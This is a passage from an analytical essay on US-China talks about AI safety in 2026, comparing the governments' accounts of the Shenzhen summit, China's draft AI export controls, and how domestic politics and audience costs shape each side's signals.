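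Bessent described the plans more fully on 10 November. He said the two sides would use the coming meetings in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other about safety problems, and would share ways of testing advanced AI systems. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other talks would deal with misuse. The Chinese text of September has nothing about testing, so on that point Bessent was describing either a private understanding or an American hope. China's later account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't confirm that the two sides discussed testing.

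### Shenzhen, phrase by phrase

The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced no negotiated text on AI. The fullest official record is the Chinese one, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). The American version comes from interviews and a press conference, and the United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times reported on the summit.

| Point | What Trump and Bessent said | The Chinese readout |
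|---|---|---|
| Status | Trump and Xi "agreed" | Xi said that the two countries "should" act |
| Human control | Humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | AI "always" under human control |
| Military AI | No autonomy in "major military actions" | Nothing |
| Limits | "Joint guardrails", with at least minimal limits | "Communication and coordination" against risks |
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence | AI in Xi's remarks, super intelligence in Trump's |
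| Next step | Work together on rules, with no date | An action plan for the whole relationship |

In the Chinese record, the two presidents reached no agreement on AI in Shenzhen. Xi's sentence on AI comes at the end of a long paragraph of his own remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migration and telephone fraud. He says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump said that he wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. A later paragraph gives what both sides agreed, and its only new commitment is to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", in the English of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

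The wording also leaves some room for interpretation, because the Chinese term 安全风险 can mean either safety risks or security risks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) translates it as "safety risks", which sounds closer to American concerns about uncontrolled models, but the original would also cover hacking and political subversion.

Bessent's version was much more specific, but it changed during a single CNBC interview. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", then ruled out autonomy in "major military actions". The Straits Times reports that he later said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

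These are three different rules. Suppose a general orders an air campaign, and an AI system then chooses and attacks every target without asking anyone. The first rule would forbid this, because the system makes military decisions on its own throughout the campaign. The second might allow it, depending on whether each strike counts as a major action. The third would allow it, because a human launched the operation.

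Trump's account makes a detailed military agreement less likely. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimal limits on superintelligence. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 in *特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. He also told Fox News that he and Xi would work together on "reasonable rules". ANP's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington responded the same day with Xi's sentence about communication, coordination and human control. The embassy neither confirmed nor denied the rules. At a press conference the next day, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) was also cautious, reporting that he said the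 two countries "could" work together on safeguards.

Neither president brought the officials who would have to carry out a rule on military AI. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists the officials present. Trump had his secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury, his trade representative, White House aides and the ambassador to China. Xi had He Lifeng, the finance and foreign ministers, the head of the economic planning agency and several senior party officials. Neither list includes a defence minister or a general. The closest to an AI official was the planning chief, whose agency had promised faster AI legislation.

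The three-way declaration with Russia on the same day would have been a natural place for a norm on military AI. Xinhua published its four points in full, and the last is about reducing nuclear risks. None of them mentions AI, not even to repeat the 2024 commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. This may be because Russia also had to agree to any new sentence.

Bessent described an agreement that China did not record, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement released after the talks contains it. One possible explanation is that Xi agreed privately but did not want to publish a limit on his armed forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. A broad rule could slow those decisions.

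It seems more likely that Xi repeated his usual line about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent applied it to military decisions. China published the nuclear commitment in 2024, so it does not object in principle to a written norm on military AI. In September, the White House had already presented Chinese politeness about a name as an agreement. But Beijing has not contradicted Bessent. Until one of the governments explains the understanding, the safest reading is that China supports human control of AI in general and has made no new military commitment.

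It is also unclear whether the exchange that both governments had promised for November was a separate meeting. The Korea Times took the White House's wording in September to refer to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the first exchange of the Super Intelligence Dialogue was part of a broader conversation between the two presidents. The Chinese readout does not mention the Dialogue or the incident channel.

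### The four tests applied

Four things indicate whether China was seeking a deal: who made the first proposal, what China offered to give up, whether it would accept checks, and whether it sent people who could negotiate.

| Encounter | First proposal | What China gave up | Checks | Chinese delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Unclear; the presidents had agreed to talks in 2023 | Nothing | Not applicable | Foreign policy officials |
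| Lima, November 2024 | Probably American | The option of automated nuclear launch | Not applicable | Xi |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Probably American | Officials' time | Not applicable | Xi |
| New York, September 2026 | American | Nothing yet | None agreed for incident reports | He Lifeng and trade negotiators |
| Washington, September 2026 | American | Officials' time and an undefined duty to communicate | None agreed for incident reports | Xi |
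| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unclear | Nothing in writing | Not applicable | Xi, with economic and foreign policy officials |

China's negotiators are more senior than they were in Geneva, which suggests that Beijing now takes the subject more seriously, but their technical knowledge has not visibly increased. A vice premier can commit the government to a telephone line, but he would need specialists' help to agree on which AI model failures should trigger a call. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University told ChinaTechNews' source that China might be ready to create a party "leading group" on AI, the kind of body it uses to coordinate several agencies. Such a group would give the Americans a clearer counterpart.

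The United States also gave up little in these encounters. It kept its main export controls and, as far as the published record shows, did not propose a cap on training or an inspection of data centres at any of the six. China has therefore never refused a verified limit on AI. The encounters are good evidence about China's interest in a dialogue and an incident channel, but much weaker evidence about how it would answer a serious offer of anything more demanding.

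### Tariffs, rare earths and coal

The September summit also produced Chinese commitments that were more detailed than those on AI. China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. It decided to control exports of two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, according to CBS News, and the two sides settled on lower tariffs for $30 billion of goods in each direction. The AI commitments contain no quantities, and their only date is for the next conversation. This is partly because safety is harder to quantify than coal imports. But the governments could have set a start date for the incident channel or named the offices at each end, and they did neither.

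Even a deal with specific figures may not take effect quickly. The Straits Times noted that the first accounts of the Shenzhen summit gave no starting date for the tariff cuts.

China's promises on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, are a closer parallel to the AI channel because they are vague. China restricted exports of these metals in 2025 in response to American tariffs. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House announced that China would "address U.S. concerns" about shortages of minerals such as yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium (fnnews, 2026). In September the White House was still working with China to return shipments to "appropriate levels". A vague promise to share news of AI incidents would be harder to enforce, because customs officials can weigh a shipment of yttrium, but if a Chinese laboratory fails to report an incident,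 nobody outside it may find out.

The AI talks also overlap with deadlines in the trade dispute. The truce of October 2025 was due to end on 10 November 2026, and the governments extended it by two months at the summit where they created the Dialogue. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told the reporters in Shenzhen that China needed to stop the "spiral" of American export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for stopping it. By her account, Xi had good reason to be agreeable about any subject Trump raised, including AI.

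Beijing has nevertheless kept its disputes with Washington over chips and supply chains separate from the AI talks when it could have linked them. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the chip rule of 16 November. The day before, Washington had announced that nine partner countries had joined it in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including against theft and smuggling. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, criticised what VOA paraphrased as "closed, exclusive groupings", but said that the two governments were still in contact about the summit. Xi then met Trump and repeated his position on human control. If Beijing regarded the AI talks purely as leverage, it might have threatened to suspend them that week.

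This is only a partial test, since cancelling a summit that China was hosting would have hurt Xi far more than losing the AI talks. The trade truce's 10 January deadline is a better test. If the truce collapses but the AI Dialogue continues, China will have shown some interest in AI talks for their own sake.

### China's own draft controls

On 16 October, between the Washington and Shenzhen summits, China proposed export controls of its own on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.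 ChinaTalk reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse. If preventing misuse is the main aim, the exemption greatly weakens the draft, because it covers most leading Chinese models. The draft makes more sense as protection for valuable know-how that companies have not yet published, such as methods for running large clusters.

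A licensing system for AI could also give China something to trade, as its controls on rare earths did when they became a subject of negotiation with Washington within months. But the leverage would be much weaker, because American companies need Chinese AI technology less than they need Chinese minerals.

The draft is ambiguous evidence about whether China will seek a deal. China asked for nothing in return and made none of it conditional on American behaviour. But to keep any promise to withhold dangerous models from third parties, China would need a legal way to stop companies from exporting them, and it is now building one. China's motive should be clearer from the final list. If Beijing removes the exemption for the most capable open models, it will be giving up real influence for the sake of safety. If it offers to relax the list when Washington relaxes chip controls, the draft was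 mainly about trade.

### Mistaking acceptance for initiative

Someone who read only Chinese accounts could easily conclude that China had taken the initiative. Li Yan, who directs an institute for technology and cybersecurity at a Chinese state think tank, wrote after the Washington summit that China had put forward "a pragmatic path of cooperation". Li quoted Xi's call to continue the AI dialogue, then suggested that the two countries could create a system for warning each other of risks and safety incidents. Bessent had announced an American proposal for such a system days before Xi spoke. Li did not claim that the system was China's idea, but a reader who had not seen Bessent's remarks would probably think it was.

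Official readouts encourage the same error. Each government writes mainly about its own leader, so Xi "calls for" or "stresses" things that the other side may have suggested first. Bessent had already announced the dialogue when Xi told Trump on 24 September that their countries could continue talking about AI. The word "agree" also hides who proposed an idea, because it applies equally to the side that wrote the proposal and the side that accepted it.

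Bessent made the American proposals, so judging which government wanted the channel means comparing him with He Lifeng, who made no public proposal. Comparing Trump with Xi can mislead, because Trump arrived at the summit rejecting guardrails while Xi spoke gravely about human control, which made Xi look like the one seeking an agreement.

The best way to avoid this error is to find the first specific version of each idea. Bessent was first with the restart of the dialogue, on 14 May, before Guo confirmed it; with the notification mechanism, on 20 September; and with the plan to share testing methods, on 10 November. China's clearest claim to being first is on the general principle of human control, which Xi set out in July, but a principle does not require the other government to do anything in particular.

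Three American firsts out of three may sound conclusive, and a rough calculation shows why they are not. Suppose that a China eager for these arrangements would have made the first proposal half the time, while a China merely willing to accept them would have done so only 10% of the time. The chance of seeing three American proposals is then

eager: 0.5³ ≈ 0.13

willing: 0.9³ ≈ 0.73

The record would favour willingness by almost six to one. But American officials brief reporters constantly and Chinese officials rarely do. If half of all Chinese proposals stayed secret and the public gave the Americans credit for them, the figures would become

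eager: 0.75³ ≈ 0.42

willing: 0.95³ ≈ 0.86

That ratio is only about two to one. The true ratio is probably lower, because the three proposals came from the same official in the same six months and so are not really independent.

There are hints that China asks for more in private than in public. Participants in unofficial meetings between academics and retired officials say the meetings help prepare for formal talks, and ChinaTechNews reports that China wants more of them. American officials are sceptical and allege that China sends spies. The informal suggestion of visits to nuclear sites, which a source attributed to the Chinese side, also became public only through a leak. If Beijing did want to explore a limit on AI, it might well first raise the idea through a retired official at a private conference, and Washington might dismiss it.

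## Allowing for domestic politics in Washington and Beijing

If Chinese officials ask for more in private than in public, one reason may be that people at home hear their public statements. Trump also speaks to his voters and to American companies, even when reporters ask him about Xi. Two ideas from political science help separate what a leader says for people at home from what he says to the other government.

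### Bargaining at home and abroad at once

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with the people at home whose support the deal needs. Their approval may be formal, such as a vote in the US Senate, or informal, such as the consent of the ministries that would carry out the agreement. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win approval at home a win-set. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

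In the division of 100, both countries prefer any split that gives the United States between 70 and 90 to a race. If Congress would block anything below 85, the American president can credibly hold out for 85, and the midpoint of the remaining deals rises from 80 to 87.5. A small win-set, the range of deals that could be approved at home, therefore helps a negotiator as long as some deal is still possible. But if powerful people in Beijing would reject any Chinese share below 20, the United States can get at most 80, and no split satisfies both them and Congress. Each government gains by exaggerating the opposition it faces at home, and if both do so, they may miss a deal that both presidents wanted.

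Divisions at home can also make a deal easier. Putnam's opening example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Some people in each government already wanted the policy for domestic reasons, and foreign pressure helped them win the argument.

The other idea is the audience cost, which is the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat or commitment and then backing down. Fearon, who also wrote the bargaining model of war, popularised the idea in 1994. If breaking a promise would hurt a leader at home, foreigners have more reason to believe the promise.

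But the public can punish only what it finds out about. Suppose that a government would gain g by breaking a promise, that exposure would cost it a at home, and that the chance of exposure is d. It keeps the promise if

d × a > g

Audience costs cannot replace inspectors, however much the Chinese public dislikes broken promises, because the public may not learn of a violation. An open withdrawal from a treaty is certain to be noticed, but a hidden training run might escape foreign attention for months, and Chinese censors could keep it from the Chinese public for much longer. If a leader would gain 5 by secretly exceeding a cap on AI training and lose 20 if exposed, the chance of exposure must be above 25% to deter cheating.

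### Who in Washington would have to agree

American voters are more willing to slow AI than their president. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to KSL. MundoNow's *Trump Rejects Slowing AI Development Despite Growing Warnings* (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which 70% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Even among Trump's supporters, 44% told Politico's pollsters they would prefer a pause if one were possible, according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint US-China venture to develop AI*.

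These questions were about AI in general, so support for an agreement with China could be higher or lower. Some people who want a pause would not trust Beijing to keep one. Others oppose slowing down only because China might not, and a mutual limit would remove their objection if they trusted the inspections.

Before the midterm elections, Republican leaders in Congress accepted the idea of safeguards but rejected a slowdown. House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). He also told Fox Business that heavy regulation would mean losing the race to China. Senators from both parties tried to agree on a bill but could not. Ted Cruz, one of the Republicans involved, hoped to return to it after the election. Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI safety, jobs and the protection of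 children.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. American safety rules would make some agreements with China easier, because American companies would already have to do much of what a deal required. Either party could block a formal treaty, which needs two-thirds of the Senate, as Republicans did with the test ban in 1999, but a dialogue or an incident channel needs no vote. Democrats may not want to give China chips in exchange for a deal, since the main chip controls date from the Biden administration.

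A split between the Treasury and Commerce makes it harder for the administration to trade chips for safety promises. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China for commercial reasons, so he has little need to ask for safety promises in return. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants safety arrangements but takes a harder line on chips. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that he told reporters in September that laboratories should be accountable for what they create and that staying ahead of China was important. Beijing can hope to get chips from Lutnick or a safety deal from Bessent, each without the other.

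The companies are divided too. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that development should slow down, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants to sell more chips in China. A company that wants to slow down would lose customers if it did so alone, so it has a reason to want a rule that also binds its rivals, including Chinese ones. For now, the companies have only made promises to Trump. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding" and described as "tremendous self-regulation". The accord lets him show worried voters that he is doing something about AI without asking China for anything.

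Trump's position changed less between September and November than the headlines suggest. On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he attacked a conspiracy the next day. On 29 September he said that working with China would mean "giving a lot of secrets" away. When he announced "joint guardrails" in November, only the word "joint" was new. By then the election was over and he had just been Xi's guest. The announcement committed him to very little because he gave no details. It is weak evidence that Washington would accept a modest agreement, and almost no evidence about whether it would accept a limit that would slow American companies.

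### Why no lead may feel large enough

Trump argues against cooperation because he says America is far ahead, while Johnson argues against regulation because he says America could lose. Both arguments support the same policy, so measuring America's lead more accurately would not change it.

Qian attributes this to anxiety. Since DeepSeek's success surprised Washington, she argues, many Americans have suspected that China has some hidden advantage that benchmarks miss. She calls six such beliefs the "but China" bundle. Some are about the inputs to AI, such as talent, electricity and data, and others are about how widely people use Chinese models. When one worry fades, people can cite another to justify waiting.

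Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although people point to well-known researchers who have returned to China. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. China also doesn't necessarily have more data, though people assume that a surveillance state must. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, and China's big platforms keep their material from outsiders and from each other. Models also gain less from raw text than they used to. Qian cites an estimate that the later stages of training, which need specialised data, will take 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024.

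Qian's facts are better evidence than her diagnosis, which relies partly on conversations during one visit. A government could also have a sensible reason to want a larger lead. If its lead is seven months but could be four, a careful government would slow down alone by no more than four months, and would want a longer lead so that it could slow down for longer. But Qian's account is persuasive because nobody she asked could name a lead that would be enough, and an official who was merely being careful should be able to give a number in advance.

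Her argument applies mainly to a unilateral slowdown. Under a mutual limit, American safety would depend on whether inspectors could detect Chinese cheating early enough for the United States to respond, and a lead is only one way to gain that time. People who answer a proposal for mutual limits with "get ahead first" are therefore often arguing against a unilateral slowdown instead.

### Who in Beijing would have to agree

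Xi can overrule any Chinese ministry, so the formal part of the two-level game is simple in Beijing. The informal part is not. The agencies that share responsibility for AI decide much of what reaches Xi's desk, and they would have to carry out whatever he signed. Judging by their duties and their conduct, their interests probably look like this:

| Group | What it wants | What it would resist |
|---|---|---|
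| Ministry of State Security | Protection from AI-assisted hacking and foreign influence | Foreign inspectors, and incident reports that expose Chinese weaknesses |
| Foreign ministry | Standing abroad and a larger role for the UN | Openly accepting second place |
| Commerce ministry | Fewer American export controls | A safety deal that leaves the controls in place |
| Economic planning agency | Chinese chips, and AI throughout industry | Dependence on American suppliers, or a cap on data centres |
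| People's Liberation Army | Faster decisions than its enemies can make | Limits on military AI |
| AI companies | More compute and foreign customers | A training cap, or a ban on releasing open models |
| Safety scientists | Shared research and testing | Losing foreign contacts in a trade dispute |

An exchange of safety practices comes closest to the pattern of the Bonn summit, because people in both capitals already want better tests for their own reasons. China's planning agency has promised safety standards, and safety scientists such as Zeng Yi could use American methods to argue for stricter ones. In Washington, the companies have promised to bring in outside auditors.

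No such group backs a verified limit, except perhaps the scientists, who have the least power. Foreigners can easily overestimate the scientists' influence because they meet them at conferences far more often than they meet security officials. The Ministry of State Security might welcome a cap on American models that find flaws in Chinese software, but it would be among the first to object to American inspectors. The leadership can overrule such objections, as it did over the test ban in 1996, but it was under heavy international pressure then, and nobody is putting that kind of pressure on China over AI now.

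An American offer of more H200s would be an awkward way to win support for a deal. It would please Chinese AI companies but annoy the officials who have been holding back imports, and Xi needs those officials to carry out the deal.

Chinese officials also tell the public that the United States is trying to contain China and that China must rely on itself. Every new American control supports this message and helps the planning agency argue for domestic chips. Accepting an American-designed limit on Chinese AI would be hard to reconcile with it.

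### How far public opinion binds the party

Chinese citizens cannot vote Xi out, but the party watches their opinions closely. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) surveyed 5,375 adults in 2014 and 2015 to test whether audience costs exist in China. In the first two of three surveys, people read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that China stayed out, and others that it threatened to act and then backed down. Even when the threat was only verbal, disapproval was 12 percentage points higher among those who read that China backed down. In the third survey, about a UN peacekeeping mission, people objected to broken commitments mainly because breaking them might damage China's reputation.

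The size of the effect is uncertain. It was 5.6 points in the first survey and 14 in the second, and the online respondents were younger, better educated and more urban than the population. Li and Chen also told respondents plainly that the government had backed down, which state media would not do. The result shows that many Chinese people dislike broken promises, but not that breaking one would do Xi much political harm.

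A government can sometimes make threats it doesn't carry out without losing support at home. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* reports two survey experiments on China's territorial disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of vague threats that the government didn't act on. When the commerce ministry threatens unspecified countermeasures against American chip rules, it may therefore gain approval at home without acting.

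Airing a specific grievance is riskier. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, found that leaders who complain of foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act firmly. If the same is true of disputes over technology, each time Beijing denounces containment, a later concession to Washington would draw a little more disapproval at home.

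Beijing can reduce public disapproval of backing down when it wants to. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) asked Chinese respondents about a hypothetical conflict with Japan and tested ways to make a retreat acceptable. Leaders could calm the public by accepting UN mediation, stressing the economic cost of war, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country, or threatening sanctions instead of force. American military threats tended to make opinion more hostile. In the territorial experiments, people also approved more of restraint when the government said it would lead to success later.

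These findings suggest that the party could justify some AI deals to the public more easily than others. It could present a limit endorsed by the UN as something China had always wanted, and a shared ceiling as restraint that would end with China drawing level. A freeze that left China seven months behind would be much harder to present as a step toward future success. All these experiments concern war or territory, though, and the public may care less about training caps.

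The party can stir up public anger or calm it, so foreigners try to infer its intentions from which it does. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) argues that allowing nationalist protests signals resolve, because they are dangerous to allow and hard to suppress. *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb 2026) finds that a wave of online anger in 2012 helped deter the Philippines from resisting when China seized Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. Newspaper editorials about Anthropic are a much weaker signal because they carry far less risk than street protests.

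Beijing often tells foreigners that popular nationalism limits its room to compromise, as Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes. A negotiator gets better terms when few deals would be acceptable at home, so Beijing would have reason to say this even if it could persuade the public to accept a compromise within a month.

### One remark from start to finish

On 26 September, two days after receiving Xi at the White House, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In the version CBS News published, he continued: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Someone who read only this version could conclude that Trump had learned from Xi that China wanted a slowdown, which would be important evidence about whether Beijing will seek a deal.

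Trump was probably referring to his American critics when he said "they", and mentioning China only as the country that America leads. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* reports that, just before the sentence about progress, he mocked people who want brakes on AI because "everybody's going to be dead", and compared their warnings with those about global warming and Russia.

His listeners included:

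- voters, five weeks before the midterms, most of whom thought slowing AI would be good
- members of Congress, some of whom had wanted an AI breakthrough at the summit and were complaining that he had wasted the chance
- technology executives, whom he was to meet three days later
- Beijing, which had just agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel
- his own officials, who had to negotiate the details of both

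For nearly all of them, the remark served a purpose unrelated to what China wanted. He was telling voters that the critics were alarmists, Congress that no opportunity had been lost, and the executives that he would not slow them down.

Trump would almost certainly have said much the same even if Xi had shown no interest in slowing AI, because he had been saying it for over a year. In August 2025 he said that America was "substantially leading China", according to a transcript kept by The American Presidency Project. In April 2026 he said that it led by "quite a bit", according to a transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Signs an Executive Order Expanding Retirement Accounts* (2026), and by August he was saying "a lot", according to Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κάνει... rebranding στην AI και δοκιμάζει τον όρο «Υπερνοημοσύνη»*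 reported that, days before Xi arrived, Trump refused to restrict AI, which he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

If he meant his critics, then, the remark was about equally likely whatever Xi wanted, and the evidence ratio is 1. Allow a one-in-five chance that he meant China, and suppose that he would be twice as likely to accuse China of wanting a slowdown if it really did. The overall ratio is

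0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

A reader who initially put the chance that China wanted a mutual slowdown at 10% would raise it to about 12%. Even that increase is generous, because Trump had posted on 24 September that China, like him, wanted to leave superintelligence exactly where it was, which is the opposite of wanting to slow it down. He also said that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about it", so he had little to report about what Beijing wanted.

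The remark is better evidence about Trump. It makes an American offer of a verified limit less likely, which affects China's choices whatever China wants. In the same exchange, he put the American lead at a year or more, perhaps two, while the measured lead is about seven months. If he believes the lead is that long, he will see little reason to hurry into a deal.

The same method works for the *Global Times* editorial that called Amodei's plan a Cold War playbook. Its audiences were nationalist readers at home, foreigners following the argument, and developing countries that China wants on its side. Even if Beijing had secretly wanted a mutual limit, the paper would probably have attacked a plan that asked for tighter chip controls on China, though the party might have asked its newspapers for a softer tone 11 days before Xi's arrival in Washington. If the chance of such an attack was 80%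 if Beijing wanted a limit and 95% if it did not, the editorial lowers a 10% estimate that Beijing wants one to just under 9%. Despite its harsh language, the editorial is only slight evidence against a deal.

### How each side hears the other

Foreigners rarely apply this discount. When Johnson warned Americans about losing to China, he was arguing against regulation at home. *Global Times* then used his, Bessent's and Amodei's words in an article about containment that Sputnik carried to foreign readers. One expert quoted in the article, Ma Jihua, said American officials wanted to preserve their country's technological hegemony and the companies' talk of slowing down was a way to put pressure on China. "No company will actually slow down," he added. Another, Li Yong, thought companies were using the risks of AI to protect their investments.

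On this view, Americans are containing China whether they want to slow AI or refuse to slow it, so nothing an American could say would count against it. Some Americans reason in the same way about Beijing. If Xi calls for human control of AI, they conclude that he wants to slow the United States down, and if a Chinese newspaper attacks a slowdown, they conclude that China plans to race. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), each country sees the other as the problem.

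Each government has to satisfy people at home as well as the other side, and an argument that helps with one can hurt with the other. Amodei's demand for stricter chip controls probably made his plan easier to defend in Washington, where the usual objection to slowing down is that China would catch up, but Chinese newspapers seized on that demand. Chinese scientists who want stricter safety rules have to show that they aren't repeating an American argument for holding China back.

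Research on other disputes suggests that explaining the other side's view may not help much. A study listed by the University of Hong Kong ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States and found signs in both publics of the security dilemma, where one country's efforts to protect itself look threatening to the other. Asking people to take the other side's perspective could backfire when they felt their identity or goals were threatened. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* also reports a survey in which Chinese publicity during an imagined crisis moved foreign analysts more towards standing firm than towards compromise.

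### Signals worth more than their audience

A statement deserves more weight when it hurts the speaker politically at home, or when he would have had no reason to make it unless he meant it. Bessent publicly proposed an incident channel on 20 September, while the president was telling voters that fears about AI were a hoax. Bessent had a reputation for toughness on chips and gained little at home by proposing a safety arrangement with Beijing, so his proposal is good evidence that part of the administration wants one.

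The matching texts that the two governments published after the September summit are also still good evidence after allowing for domestic politics, because each government had to defend nearly the same words to its own side. Beijing's decision not to suspend the AI dialogue over the November chip rule is somewhat weaker evidence, but it still counts because Beijing could easily have defended a suspension at home.

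The survival warning in *Qiushi* is harder to interpret. The journal's main readers are party officials, and telling them that AI might threaten human survival does not support the story of American containment, which makes the warning more believable as a sign of real concern. But the same essay attacked export controls, so its author conceded nothing to Washington.

Chinese media could provide an earlier sign than any summit that Beijing would accept a limit on AI. The Communist Party would have to prepare its officials and the public first, probably with the kinds of argument that Quek and Johnston tested. State newspapers might write about the harm an AI race could do, or describe a limit as a Chinese idea with UN backing, and they might also stop treating every American proposal as containment. Beijing could publish such articles just to look responsible, but it would have less reason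 to publish them in Chinese, for readers at home, while its ministries were still complaining about chip restrictions.
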